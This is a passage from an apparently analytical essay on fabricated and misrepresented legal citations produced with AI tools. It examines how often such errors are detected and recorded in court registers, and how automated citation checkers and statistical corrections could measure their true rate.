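Nobody told a court the cases were invented until Torres's second attempt to revive his appeal, at least eleven months after the hearing. Munoz's lawyer replied that *Twigg* was "a legitimate California Supreme Court case" and supplied two more false citations for it. The appeal judges fined the lawyer $5,000. In their opinion, which is among the materials for the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, they agreed that the family court had erred but let the order stand because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it.

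James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, says fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents, a process he calls citation laundering (Mixon 2026, *Citation Laundering*). Munoz's lawyer excused herself by saying she had assumed that citations in the trial court's record "had already been vetted". If other readers make the same assumption, a false citation becomes harder to catch each time someone repeats it.

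A judge can also ignore a correct warning about a false citation. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had asked for a protective order for her son. The father's lawyer cited a nonexistent case and misstated the law, and the mother's lawyer told the trial judge so. The judge still copied the father's passage into her ruling almost word for word, including a missing space after a section symbol. The appeal court reversed the ruling in May 2026, but the error would have stood if the mother had not appealed.

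The Supreme Court of Georgia's *Payne v. State* (2026) gives some idea of how many errors a careful reader can miss. Hannah Payne, serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI to draft most of the order denying her request and did not verify the citations, and the trial court issued the order. In March 2026 the Supreme Court identified nine citations in the order that were invented or did not support the point. The prosecutor then identified twelve more bad citations in her trial briefs, and the justices found another. Two of these later citations, *Bryant v. State* and *Hamm v. State*, were also in the trial court's order. The justices' first list had therefore missed at least two of eleven bad citations in the order, although they already knew it was unreliable.

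All three trial orders came to light through appeals, and many losing parties never appeal. Federal judges have made similar mistakes. Bloomberg Government reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticized two of them for publishing faulty rulings.

### Volunteers and legal databases

Most of the volunteers who help with the registers search for decisions, which raises r, the chance that a register includes a decision, but does not change d. The same is largely true of Westlaw and Lexis, because their warnings appear on court decisions, usually disciplinary ones, and somebody has normally found the error by then. UNC Law Library says Westlaw adds its warning within a day or two of loading the case.

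How the databases handle fake citations affects later readers. Both companies try not to link a fake citation to anything, though each has occasionally linked one to the real case at the cited location. Lexis plans to let users jump to the first suspected fake in a decision and see what kind it is. This could stop a lawyer from copying *Varghese* out of the *Mata* order, but it would not catch a newly fabricated citation in an unread brief.

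### How the two main checks combine

Suppose the opponent notices a false citation with probability a, and the court notices independently with probability b. The citation escapes only if both miss it, so

d = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If, hypothetically, opposing counsel has a 40% chance of noticing a false citation and the court has a 25% chance, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6 × 0.75, or 55%, assuming the two are independent. For an unopposed motion, it drops to 25%. The independence assumption is optimistic, because if judges leave checking to the lawyers and the lawyers expect the court to do it, both may miss the same citations.

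Published decisions are a poor source for estimating a. Judges tend to discuss the opponent's checking when it has failed, as in *Noland*, so a sample of such remarks would understate how often opponents catch false citations. A court could get a fair estimate by having its staff check a random sample of briefs before reading the replies, then calculating what share of the false citations they found had also been flagged by the opponents.

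### Where detection is weakest

A case that settles early may end before a judge has studied the briefs. A fake citation in them may then go unrecorded, even if the opponent found it and used it to get better settlement terms. The same can happen when a motion is withdrawn.

False citations can also be missed when a matter has not been published in the official case records. In October 2025 the South Australian Employment Tribunal announced in a media release that it had referred a practitioner to the regulator for citing fake cases. The matter had not yet appeared in those records when the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession wrote its report, so anyone who searched only published decisions would have missed it.

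US state courts are probably the biggest gap in Charlotin's register. UNSW cites an estimate that they handle 66 million cases a year, far more than the federal courts, but they accounted for only about 340 of the register's 1,058 US cases in June 2026. Many of the 66 million are traffic cases and other matters in which nobody files a legal argument, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, it would be surprising if state litigants produced fewer than half as many fabricated citations as federal litigants. More likely, fewer people notice them in state courts or fewer judges write about them.

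### Do pro se litigants and small firms err more?

Pro se litigants account for 59% of the US rows in Vaquill AI's count from October 2026, and lawyers for 39%. The law firm MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* offers a baseline: pro se cases made up 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019. Taking the remaining 73% as lawyers' cases gives a ratio of

(59 / 27) / (39 / 73) ≈ 4

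so pro se litigants have about four times as many recorded cases per lawsuit. The comparison is loose. The register includes state courts, where more people appear without a lawyer. And prisoners' civil rights petitions made up 69% of the federal pro se cases, though few prisoners can use a chatbot.

Even a true ratio of four between pro se litigants and lawyers could come from four modest differences. Pro se litigants might be 1.4 times as likely as lawyers to draft with AI, 1.4 times as likely to get a draft with an error, 1.4 times as likely to leave the error in, and 1.4 times as likely to have someone notice it. Multiplied together, these give 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. The ratio therefore would not mean that pro se litigants get four times as many errors from their AI tools.

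Unequal access to legal databases may explain why some false citations are noticed more often than others. Someone who sues a company or a government agency without a lawyer usually faces a lawyer with access to Westlaw or Lexis. When that lawyer cites a false case, the pro se litigant may have no easy way to check it. Liu and colleagues warn that poor checking tools put litigants without subscriptions at a disadvantage. False citations may therefore be most likely to go unnoticed when lawyers make them against unrepresented people.

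It is less clear whether judges write more about false citations by lawyers or by pro se litigants. A judge can dismiss a hopeless pro se claim without mentioning its citations, whereas a lawyer's false citation raises questions of professional discipline, which give the judge more reason to mention it. But UNSW suspects that official reports understate the number of cases involving lawyers, partly because some courts protect the lawyers' identities.

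Small and solo practices made up 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample, but large firms may correct more of their errors before a judge writes about them. Large firms' errors are not necessarily harder to notice. The opponents of a firm like Sullivan & Cromwell can afford to check everything, so d is probably high for its filings.

After one recorded case, a lawyer is also more likely to have another recorded. Cronkite News (2025) reports that a federal judge ordered Maren Bam, who had filed fake citations in a disability benefits case, to send the sanctions order to the judge in each of her other cases as attorney of record. This gave those judges a reason to examine her work. Bam, a solo practitioner, is one of the five lawyers who appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, and closer checking could explain some of these repeat appearances.

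### Why more people check now

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says in the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that lawyers used to check an opponent's citations only if they "seemed off or questionable". Publicity about *Mata* and later cases gave lawyers a reason to check ordinary-looking citations too.

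Courts have since put more pressure on parties to catch false citations and report them. In July 2025 a Texas federal court said in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* that it expected all parties to report such errors. In November a Minneapolis judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer in *Nuvola v. Wright* had not checked his opponent's cases, and said that answering an argument includes a basic check of its citations. The federal appeals court in Chicago made the same complaint more mildly in *Dec v. Mullin* in March 2026.

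These judges criticised the lawyers but did not fine them. Wilkinson calls sanctions against lawyers whose own filings are accurate "somewhat of a slippery slope". Lawyers in the United States must report another lawyer's serious misconduct if they know of it, but UIC Law Library says they have no duty to investigate every filing by the other side. For now, the main penalties for missing a fake citation are embarrassment and lost fees.

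According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules in late May 2026 to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Under a California standard that took effect in September 2025, judges should verify any AI-generated material they use. The judges in *Torres Campos* pointed out that the standard, as worded, does not cover an order drafted by a lawyer, and recommended new rules on that point.

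Checking software has the least predictable effect, since either side can use it. Some filers already check one AI system's output with another. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Noland's lawyer wrote with ChatGPT and then ran the brief through Claude, Gemini and Grok. An Australian immigration lawyer researched with Claude, checked the result with Microsoft Copilot, and still filed citations to nonexistent cases. Purpose-built systems may do better, though GPT-5 missed about one in six planted errors in the test by Liu and colleagues.

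Each of these developments can change the number of recorded cases while the models stay exactly the same:

| Development | Factor it changes | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Opponents and judges notice more (d rises), but filers check more too (s falls) | Up or down |
| Fee awards, and criticism of lawyers who miss fakes | Opponents notice more (d rises) | Up |
| Verification rules such as Florida's | Filers remove more errors (s falls), but judges have a clearer breach to write about (w may rise) | Probably down if filers comply |
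| Software that filers use | Filers remove more errors (s falls) | Down |
| Software that opponents or courts use | Readers notice more (d rises) | Up |

Better detection can raise the count substantially. In the earlier example, opponents noticed 40% of false citations and courts 25%. If these shares rise to 60% and 35%, d goes from 55% to 74%, and the count rises by about a third even though the filings and models are the same. UNSW raises a similar doubt about official guidance on AI, which could reduce misuse or encourage judges to mention misuse more often.

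### Human errors blamed on AI

More checking also uncovers mistakes that no model made. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession notes that incorrect citations, weak reasoning and defective documents appeared in court long before ChatGPT. Readers who would have taken a wrong volume number for a typing error in 2019 may now take it for a hallucination.

The cause of false citations can be uncertain, as in the native title case *Murray v State of Victoria*. In the official summary, the Federal Court of Australia (2025) describes the false document citations as "generated using artificial intelligence". According to UNSW, a junior solicitor working remotely without access to the firm's documents compiled the citations with Google Scholar and did not check them. UNSW calls this an AI-assisted search, but Google Scholar is mainly a search engine for academic work, and its users can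 also copy or match references wrongly. The judge attributed the errors to inexperience and poor supervision.

The origin of *Twigg* is also uncertain. Munoz found the case in a Reddit article about pet custody by a blogger who used the name Sassafras Patterdale. The blogger may have got it from a chatbot, but the appeal judges did not establish that. Munoz's lawyer conceded only that AI tools may have supplied some of the false details she added later. People can also copy a made-up case from one document to another, so false citations in several documents may come from a single model error or may not involve a model error at all.

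The appeal judges in *H. C. v. Contreras* never mentioned AI. The invented case has the same name as a real one, *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, but a different year, volume and page. A chatbot could easily make that error, but a careless person might too, so anyone compiling a register has to decide whether to infer AI use from the error alone. When MBHB reviewed the first 129 cases in Charlotin's register, it found some in which the allegation rested on "suspicious signs of generative AI use".

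An accusation that a citation is fabricated can be partly wrong. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, an expert's declaration for Anthropic cited an article that seemed not to exist. The article was real, but someone had used Claude to format the reference, and Claude had garbled it. The judge still called the error a serious concern.

Allegations that fail completely are harder to find, because a register of court findings normally leaves out those the judge rejects. The number of rejections would help show how often people wrongly suspect AI. Wrong page numbers and misrepresented authorities are the mistakes most likely to attract a false accusation, because lawyers have always made them. An entirely invented opinion that contains its own invented citations, like *Varghese*, is much harder to explain as a slip.

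## Which kinds of citation error reach a court order

Judges probably write about an unrepresentative sample of the errors in filings, because an invented case is easier to notice than a real case that is misstated.

### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues identified five kinds of citation error in real court filings. The simplest is the non-existent citation. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a pro se litigant in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case. A search on Westlaw or Lexis usually shows whether a cited case exists. A failed search in a free database is weaker evidence, because about a tenth of the citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from federal appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021 were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of US opinions.

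In a case name mismatch, a citation gives the name of one case and the volume and page (or database number) of another. A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York federal court decision. Anyone who looks up the number and reads the case name will notice the error.

An incorrect pincite gives the right case but the wrong page. Liu and colleagues' example, a filing in *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, doesn't quite fit because the lawyer gave no pincite. The court warned that it would disregard citations without pincites. Judges may seldom write about wrong page numbers because the error causes little trouble when the passage is only a few pages away. To notice the error, a reader needs a copy with the printed page numbers, which free copies sometimes lack. Checking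 software also misses incorrect pincites more often than any other kind of citation error.

A verbatim misquote is a false quotation. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, the plaintiff attributed to the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* a quotation about the power of courts to "sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". The quotation is not in the decision, but *Chambers* does concern that power, so a lawyer who knew the case might not have been suspicious. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar example from another filing, which cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributed to it a made-up sentence about lawyers' duties. The sentence reflects principles from that litigation. To detect this kind of error, a reader has to search the opinion for the exact words.

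Content misrepresentation, also called misrepresented authority, means citing a real decision for a point it does not support. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania appeal court had emphasised in *Blackwell v. Eskin* that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision contains no such statement. Detecting this kind of error requires reading the opinion and often judging how broadly a lawyer may interpret it. When Verma asked three legal analysts whether ten citations from legal briefs supported the points they were cited for, all three agreed on only eight.

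### What the register records

Charlotin labels errors as fabricated, false quotes, misrepresented or outdated. He has no category for a wrong pincite, and presumably counts most name mismatches as fabrications. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis is preparing its own labels for fictional citations, fictional names attached to real citations, fictional quotes and fictional holdings. These match four of the five kinds of error, and also omit the wrong pincite.

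According to *Commit or Abstain?*, 933 of the register's 2,203 matters in October 2026, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support. The paper gives no totals for the other kinds, but three stretches of 50 consecutive rows, from Charlotin's list for November 2025, January 2026 and May 2026, give a fair idea:

| Dates of the decisions | Rows | With a fabrication | With a misrepresentation | With a false quotation |
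|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–18 November 2025 | 50 | 41 | 21 | 15 |
| 9–23 January 2026 | 50 | 47 | 17 | 10 |
| 19–29 May 2026 | 50 | 42 | 28 | 14 |
| All three | 150 | 130 (87%) | 66 (44%) | 39 (26%) |

The fabrications include a few invented statutes and exhibits. The percentages add up to more than 100 because 77 of the 150 rows list more than one kind of error.

Misrepresented authorities rarely appear alone. Of the 66 rows that have one, 59 also have a fabrication, and only three have no other error. This is partly because a filer who didn't check whether the cases existed is unlikely to have checked what they decided. An invented case also gives the judge a reason to check the other citations. When a filing only misstates real cases, it looks like ordinary bad advocacy, so the judge may never mention AI, and Charlotin would then have no reason to include the decision. For the last two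 reasons, the register probably misses many filings whose only fault is misrepresentation.

The number of errors in each row is less informative than the kinds of error. Of the 130 rows with a fabrication, 80 list exactly one. Sometimes that is the true number, but a judge who has found one invented case can already issue a warning and may not look for others or list them. In *Mattson & Dostal v. Rosebud Electric Cooperative*, the defendants pointed out more than one fictitious case and more than one non-existent quotation, but the row lists one of each. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether the brief contained any hallucination. The row lists one fabrication, but Charlotin's checking software, PelAIkan, found at least two, along with several misrepresentations.

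*Landberg*, the case of the loose brick, had no error type marked in the list from late May, although the appeal judges had found at least 13 bad citations. Totals from the register therefore depend on how thoroughly judges and Charlotin itemise errors, as well as on how many errors there were.

### What appears when every citation is checked

To see the mix of errors that models produce before anyone filters it, someone has to check every citation, including those that look fine. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, did this for 15 models, which answered from memory without any search tool. On a subset of 350 questions, the answers contained 5,140 citations of numbered legal norms, such as articles of a statute. GPT-5.4, acting as a grader, sorted them:

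| Result | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% |
| A real norm that does not support the claim | 45.2% |
| A norm that does not exist | 1.6% |

GPT-5.4 cited correctly 90.3% of the time, but Nvidia's Nemotron 49B did so only 23.1% of the time. Two weak models, Amazon's Nova Lite (5.8%) and Nemotron (4.9%), cited non-existent norms most often.

A legal expert and two students checked a sample of the grader's decisions without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In every disagreement, the grader had missed an error, so the true share of bad citations may be somewhat higher. GPT-5.4's score deserves the most caution because it graded itself. The researchers found that it graded its own answers more harshly than other models', but they measured this on overall quality, not on citations.

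In this test, wrong norms outnumbered non-existent ones by 28 to 1. The 150 register rows instead contain more fabricated items (236) than misrepresented ones (111). If models made the same mix of errors in court filings as in the test, an invented authority would be about 60 times as likely to reach the register as a misused real one (28 × 236/111).

That figure is almost certainly much too high, because a model can more easily miscite a statute than a case without inventing anything. A statute's articles are numbered in sequence, so a model that guesses article 40 when the answer is article 14 will usually cite a real article about something else. Four of the ten hardest written questions in the Colombian test asked for the right article of a 2022 law on conciliation. A US case citation has a name, volume, reporter and page that must all match, so a similar guess usually produces a case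 that does not exist. The same failure of recall would therefore count as a wrong norm in Bogotá and as a fabricated citation in New York.

Error rates can differ greatly between statutes and case law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in 189 exam answers by AI models. The models hallucinated 14.8% of the laws they mentioned, compared with 66.9% of the precedents. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are old, and some had relevant laws in their prompts, which lowered their error rates. The gap is still too wide to apply a result about statutes directly to case law. Most errors in the register involve case law, and only 13 of the 150 rows involve an invented, misquoted or misstated statute or other norm.

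There is some evidence that models often misstate real cases too. For their own dataset, Liu and colleagues checked 300 statements by older models that had been given a case's citation and asked what the case decided. Only 42 were right. They wanted examples of misrepresentation, so the sample may be worse than average, and lawyers usually give a chatbot more than a bare citation. Even so, the register rows would suggest that misrepresentation is the only fault in just 2% of the filings with AI errors, which is hard to believe. The register probably greatly undercounts misrepresented authorities, but neither test is close enough to American court filings to show by how much.

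### Errors that look human, and errors of omission

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright case brought by music publishers, Claude gave a reference the wrong title and authors, though the link led to the real article. A tired person copying from a list of references could have made the same mistake. Without an explanation from Anthropic's lawyers, a reader could have taken the error for an invented article or a clerical slip, depending on how carefully they checked.

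Niimi's test of academic references suggests that this kind of error is common, since the model garbled references to real papers four times as often as it invented papers. Liu and colleagues, in their test of ChatGPT versions, count a real citation with the wrong case name as hallucinated, but a judge who easily finds the intended case may call it a typing error or not mention it.

Human errors can also be mistaken for AI fabrications. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, an insurer's lawyers blamed typing errors and poor eyesight for their false citations. The judge found this "simply not credible", because whole names, dates, courts and Westlaw numbers were wrong. The court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person, not AI, had made the errors. Charlotin notes this but still lists two fabrications and two misrepresentations for the case. Liu and colleagues also mention a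 made-up citation in a Puerto Rico case from 2009, long before chatbots. Their software found more than ten citation typos in the older appeal briefs they used for testing.

Some errors leave nothing to look up, as when a brief cites ten real cases accurately but omits the one that defeats its argument. American lawyers must disclose a directly adverse decision from a court whose rulings bind the judge if the other side hasn't. A request for supporting cases, like the one made to ChatGPT in *Mata*, doesn't call for such a decision. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a lawyer found relevant cases himself, then entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. The court caught three fabrications and two misrepresentations. ChatGPT may also have left out unfavourable passages, which would have been consistent with his request.

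No register has a category for omitted precedents. The closest is Charlotin's label for outdated law, used for instance when a party relied on an overturned case, and it appears in only four of the 150 rows. When an opponent finds the missing precedent, the judge can apply it without asking why the brief left it out. Lawyers have always missed cases, so an omission alone is no reason to suspect AI.

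### Would subtler errors mean better models?

There is little sign so far that invented cases are giving way to misrepresentations and false quotations in the record, a shift that could be taken as evidence that models had improved. A Social Science Space review of incidents up to mid-December 2025 found that misrepresentations and false quotations were frequent, though less so than fabricated citations. Both kinds were present from the start, as they account for eight of the 18 errors that Charlotin lists for *Mata*.

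A proper test would compare the share of each kind of error by year across the whole register. The three stretches of 50 rows cover less than seven months. The share of rows with a misrepresentation went from 42% to 34% to 56%. It rose 14 points from November to May, but with samples this small, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10 points. If invented cases are disappearing, the number of rows with some other error but no fabrication should rise. It went from nine to three to six.

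Even a clear shift would have several possible causes. Suppose that AI drafts in one year contain 400 fabricated citations and 600 misrepresented authorities. At first nobody removes any before filing, and readers notice half of the fabrications and a tenth of the misrepresentations. The table shows what would happen to the record after four different changes, assuming that every error someone notices is recorded:

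| Change | Fabrications recorded | Misrepresentations recorded | Share misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60 | 23% |
| The model invents three quarters fewer cases | 50 | 60 | 55% |
| Filers remove three quarters of invented cases | 50 | 60 | 55% |
| Readers notice 40% of misrepresentations | 200 | 240 | 55% |
| The model misuses a real case in place of three quarters of its inventions | 50 | 90 | 64% |

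A better model and better checking by filers produce the same record. Better checking is a plausible explanation because looking up each citation is easy to automate, and it removes invented cases but leaves misstatements of real ones. Closer reading by opponents and courts produces the same mix of errors with a higher total. But the total also rises when more people draft with AI, so it can't reliably distinguish these explanations. Rules like Florida's and judges' complaints about unchecked citations encourage both checking by filers and closer reading by opponents and courts.

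The last row could describe a model with a search tool. It cites real cases it has found, but when none fits, it may cite the nearest one anyway. The drafts still contain 1,000 errors, but the number on record falls from 260 to 140 because the new errors are harder to spot. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including those that nobody has complained about.

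## Checking whole sets of filings by machine

An auditor can draw a random sample of, say, 1,000 briefs from all those filed in certain courts in a year, extract every citation, look each one up, and have people verify the ones that fail. A brief is equally likely to be sampled whether or not an opponent noticed an error, a judge wrote about it or a register listed the decision, so d, w and r drop out of the chain. The audit therefore estimates the share of filings, or of citations, that were false when they reached the court. This share differs from the model's error rate because the sample mixes AI drafts with human ones and contains only the errors that filers failed to remove.

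Measuring the rate of a rare error requires a large sample. If five of the 1,000 briefs contained a fabricated citation, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.2% to 1.2%. If the rate doubled over the next year, a second audit of the same size could easily fail to detect the change.

### Audits of court records so far

No openly available study seems to report an error rate for citations in a random sample of court filings. The closest candidate is *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, in which Ash (2026) asks what a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find. Only Law360 subscribers can read the article.

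Researchers have also audited court records for faults other than citation errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted a default judgment, which a creditor can win when the debtor does not respond. In 4% of the cases, major defects should have prevented the judgment entirely, and 32% contained errors that needed to be amended first. Faults of this kind go unnoticed when one side is absent.

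Filevine, a company that sells legal software, ran its own checker on 68 federal filings that judges had already faulted. The software flagged 38.2% of 2,073 citations and rated 8.4% as severe errors. These rates can't be applied to ordinary filings, because the sample included only faulted ones and the study gives no false-positive rate for the checker.

Courts could also collect the data themselves. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that courts try automated screening at or before filing. A court that screened every filing on arrival and kept the results would have a full count instead of a sample.

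### How accurate the checkers are

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, LePhantomCite, by taking 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021 and planting errors in half of them. They added the 300 AI-written statements about what a case had decided, and kept 390 of the 1,300 items for testing. Systems with search could take up to 30 steps per excerpt, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web or reading an opinion. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of errors that a system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right.

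| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

With search, GPT-5 found the most errors, but about three in five of its flags were wrong. It caught all non-existent citations and case name mismatches, 95.2% of misquotes and 83.2% of misrepresentations, but only 52.8% of incorrect pincites. About a fifth of the opinions that the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

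The perfect score on non-existent citations probably overstates performance on real fabrications. The test citations used made-up reporters, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter, whereas ChatGPT gave *Varghese* a real reporter and volume. GPT-5's equally good result on name mismatches is more reassuring, because both the case and the citation look real in those tests.

Whole briefs are also harder than excerpts. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the test items, even though the typical excerpt has only two citations. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000. But this version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a newer model allowed more steps would probably do better.

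Precision depends on how common errors are, and about a quarter of the citations in this benchmark are wrong (1,107 of 4,499). If the test items have the same mix, the published results imply about 40 false flags per 100 correct citations for GPT-5 and about 6 for Claude Code. (One citation can get several flags, because the systems also check quotations and descriptions of holdings.) If 1% of citations in ordinary filings were wrong, then among 10,000 citations Claude Code would flag about 63 of the 100 wrong ones and raise more than 600 false flags. Its precision would drop from 76% to about 9%, and GPT-5's would drop to about 2%.

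Verma measured false alarms directly, in a test where models received the cited text and judged whether it supported the point. On legal briefs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 5.4% of valid citations and GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 52.0%. Opus 4.6 was more cautious than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrongly flagged 11.9% of valid citations, but it caught only 54.0% of wrong page numbers, compared with Gemini's 82.7%.

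### Real citations that look false

Many false alarms come from gaps in the CourtListener database. The LePhantomCite test set includes 132 correct citations that are missing from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. In the original briefs, a tenth of citations were missing from the database. At that rate, the gaps alone would lead GPT-5 to wrongly flag about 2.5% of all citations and Gemini 6% to 7%.

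GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the missing citations in other ways, sometimes by finding an opinion that cited the same case. Relying on such opinions is sensible but fallible, because courts have repeated invented cases in their own orders, as in *Torres Campos*.

A safer rule allows a third verdict. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) studied 40,840 citations that models produced in law and other fields. It recorded a legal citation as unverifiable, not fabricated, when CourtListener had no match. According to the paper, the only error a database gap can cause is to make a real citation look fabricated. The drawback is that 35.4% of all the citations were unverifiable. In a court audit, people with access to Westlaw or Lexis would have to check the unverifiable ones.

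Liu and colleagues could not find a few of the pre-2022 briefs' citations on Westlaw, including "715 F. Supp. 270 (D.R.I. 2010)", but they were not confident that the cases did not exist.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

If an auditor knows how often a checker errs, simple algebra can correct the total. The checker flags some false citations and some correct ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

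Here the false-positive rate is the share of correct citations that the checker flags. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to AI models that grade other models' answers. It credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

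Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 84% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags 3% of citations. The true share is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.84 − 0.02), or about 1.2%. Small changes in the false-positive rate have a large effect:

| False-positive rate | True share if 3% are flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 0% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 74% or 94%, the answer would still lie between 1.1% and 1.4%.

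An auditor needs to know the checker's false-positive rate very precisely. If the checker wrongly flags 10 of 500 citations that people have confirmed as correct, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. The true share of false citations could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2.3%. With 200 false flags among 10,000 correct citations, the range for the true share narrows to between 0.9% and 1.5%, not counting sampling error in the audit itself.

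Epidemiologists had the same difficulty in 2020 with a Covid antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California. About 1.5% of participants tested positive, and the test's measured false-positive rate was 0.5%, according to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020). Another reanalysis, *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), found that the data alone could not rule out a true rate of zero, and favoured a higher figure partly on common sense. An auditor of court filings can also use outside knowledge to rule out zero, since the registers contain many false citations, but that does not help to choose between 0.5% and 2%.

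The flagged share can fall below the false-positive rate, which makes the estimate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, sets negative estimates to zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and the false-positive rate are close together. GPT-4o-mini caught 71.8% of wrong page numbers in Verma's briefs and wrongly flagged 52.0% of valid citations, so a one-point error in its false-positive rate would shift a low estimate by about five points.

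All the numbers must also use the same unit, a point that *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes about AI checkers of customer transactions. If a checker independently flags each correct citation with a probability of 2%, a clean brief with 30 citations has a 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%, chance of at least one false flag. An auditor who put the 2% into the formula for whole briefs would conclude that nearly half of such briefs contained errors. GPT-5's 84.4% detection rate is an average over errors it always catches and pincite errors it often misses, so an audit should correct its estimate for each kind of error separately.

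If people check every flag, the estimate doesn't need the false-positive rate. In the example with 3% flagged, 10,000 citations would produce 300 flags, and people would confirm about 102 of them as false. Dividing 102 by the sensitivity of 84% gives about 121 false citations, which is again about 1.2% of the total. Sensitivity is harder to measure on real filings because there are few missed citations to find. The checker would have missed only about 20 false citations among the 9,700 it did not flag, so a random check of 1,000 unflagged citations would find about two.

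### A baseline from before chatbots

A perfect checker would also flag the errors that people make. Liu and colleagues list 17 that they found in the briefs from before 2022 while examining GPT-5's apparent false alarms. One brief cited a case at 216 F.3d 659 that is actually at 276 F.3d 659, another gave "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and a third quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the decision has "jurisdiction of all". The researchers looked only at passages that GPT-5 had flagged, so the briefs may contain more errors.

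An audit can allow for such errors by running the same checker on filings from the same courts before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If sensitivity and the false-positive rate are unchanged, subtracting the formula for one period from the formula for the other gives

rise in true share = (flagged share now − flagged share before) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate no longer appears in the numerator, where it caused most of the error. If the checker flags 3% of citations now and flagged 2.2% in 2019, the rise is 0.8 / 0.82, or about one percentage point. If the false-positive rate were really 1%, the result would hardly change.

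This works only if real citations are as easy to verify as before. Liu and colleagues warn that newer models cite more obscure cases, which free databases are more likely to lack. As lawyers use such models more, a checker that relies on CourtListener could show a rise in false citations even if every new citation were real.

### What scans of scientific papers have found

Researchers have already scanned whole collections of scientific papers, which are easier to check than court filings because large public indexes list most of the works they cite. The largest scan, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each title in two open databases, removed items that were not academic works, and tried Google Scholar for the rest. The share of references without a match was fairly stable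 until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The researchers counted only the excess over the earlier level as hallucinated.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (journal articles), 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). If the trends continued to the end of the year, the total for 2025 was 146,932. This test misses references with a real title but invented authors, so the count is probably too low.

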